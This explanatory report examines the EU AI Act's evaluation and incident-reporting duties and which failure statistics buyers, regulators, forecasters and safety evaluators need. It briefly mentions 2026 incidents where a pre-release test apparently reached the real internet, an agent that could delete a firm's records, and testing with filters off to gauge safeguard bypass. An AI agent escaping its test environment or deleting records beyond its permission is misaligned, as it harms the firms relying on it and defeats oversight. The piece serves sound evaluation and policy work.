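The European Union's AI Act requires companies to look for bad cases before and after release. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models from theft. After release, they must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

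The Act specifies little about how hard evaluators should try. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, calls for elicitation strong enough to match what realistic misusers could achieve. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

The Act sets separate duties, which take effect in stages, for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. After that, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. These duties are closer to measuring typical behaviour, which suits a product whose main danger is treating thousands of applicants unfairly.

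The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when the 2026 incidents happened. Testing in real-world conditions is an exception, but it is unclear whether a test that reaches the real internet by mistake would count. Outside the Act, most risk management is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025.

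Testing before release matters partly because models are harder to repair afterwards. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a company correcting a deployed model has to work quickly, so it can't retrain the model from scratch. But reporting after release matters just as much for failures too rare for any practical test to find.

### Matching the statistic to the decision

Four people could look at the same AI agent and each need a different number.

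| Who is deciding | What they need to know | Most useful statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Will it do our work reliably? | Success rate of the product as sold, weighted by the buyer's own mix of tasks |
| Regulator | How much harm will it do to everyone, including people who don't use it? | Failure rate multiplied by the number of uses and the damage per failure |
| Forecaster | What will AI soon be able to do? | Best verified result, with its cost and how fast that cost is falling |
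| Safety evaluator | What could it do in the wrong hands or the wrong conditions? | Highest capability found with strong elicitation, and the upper bound on rare failures |

A buyer can usually ignore a one-in-a-million failure, because a firm that uses an agent 1,000 times a day would expect to see it about once in three years. A regulator has to consider everyone's use of the same agent. If that comes to 100 million uses a day, the same failure rate would produce about 100 failures a day.

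The buyer needs to consider the worst case when one mistake could be ruinous, for example if the agent can delete the firm's records. Keeping backups and withholding permission to delete anything would be cheaper and safer than running a few thousand more tests, which would not rule out such a mistake. These precautions limit the damage whatever the failure rate is.

A single success, such as the proofs that internal models produced in 2026, can be useful to a forecaster because an ability that is expensive today often becomes cheap within a year or two. But to predict how many offices will use AI next year, a forecaster needs to know how the ordinary product performs, and the proofs would mislead them.

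Safety evaluators should report results with the filters off and with them on. They can estimate what would happen if somebody bypassed the safeguards or stole the model by testing it without filters, and how hard the safeguards are to bypass by having skilled testers try. A government that saw only the unfiltered result might ban a model whose safeguards work well. If it saw only the filtered result, it wouldn't know how much depended on those safeguards.
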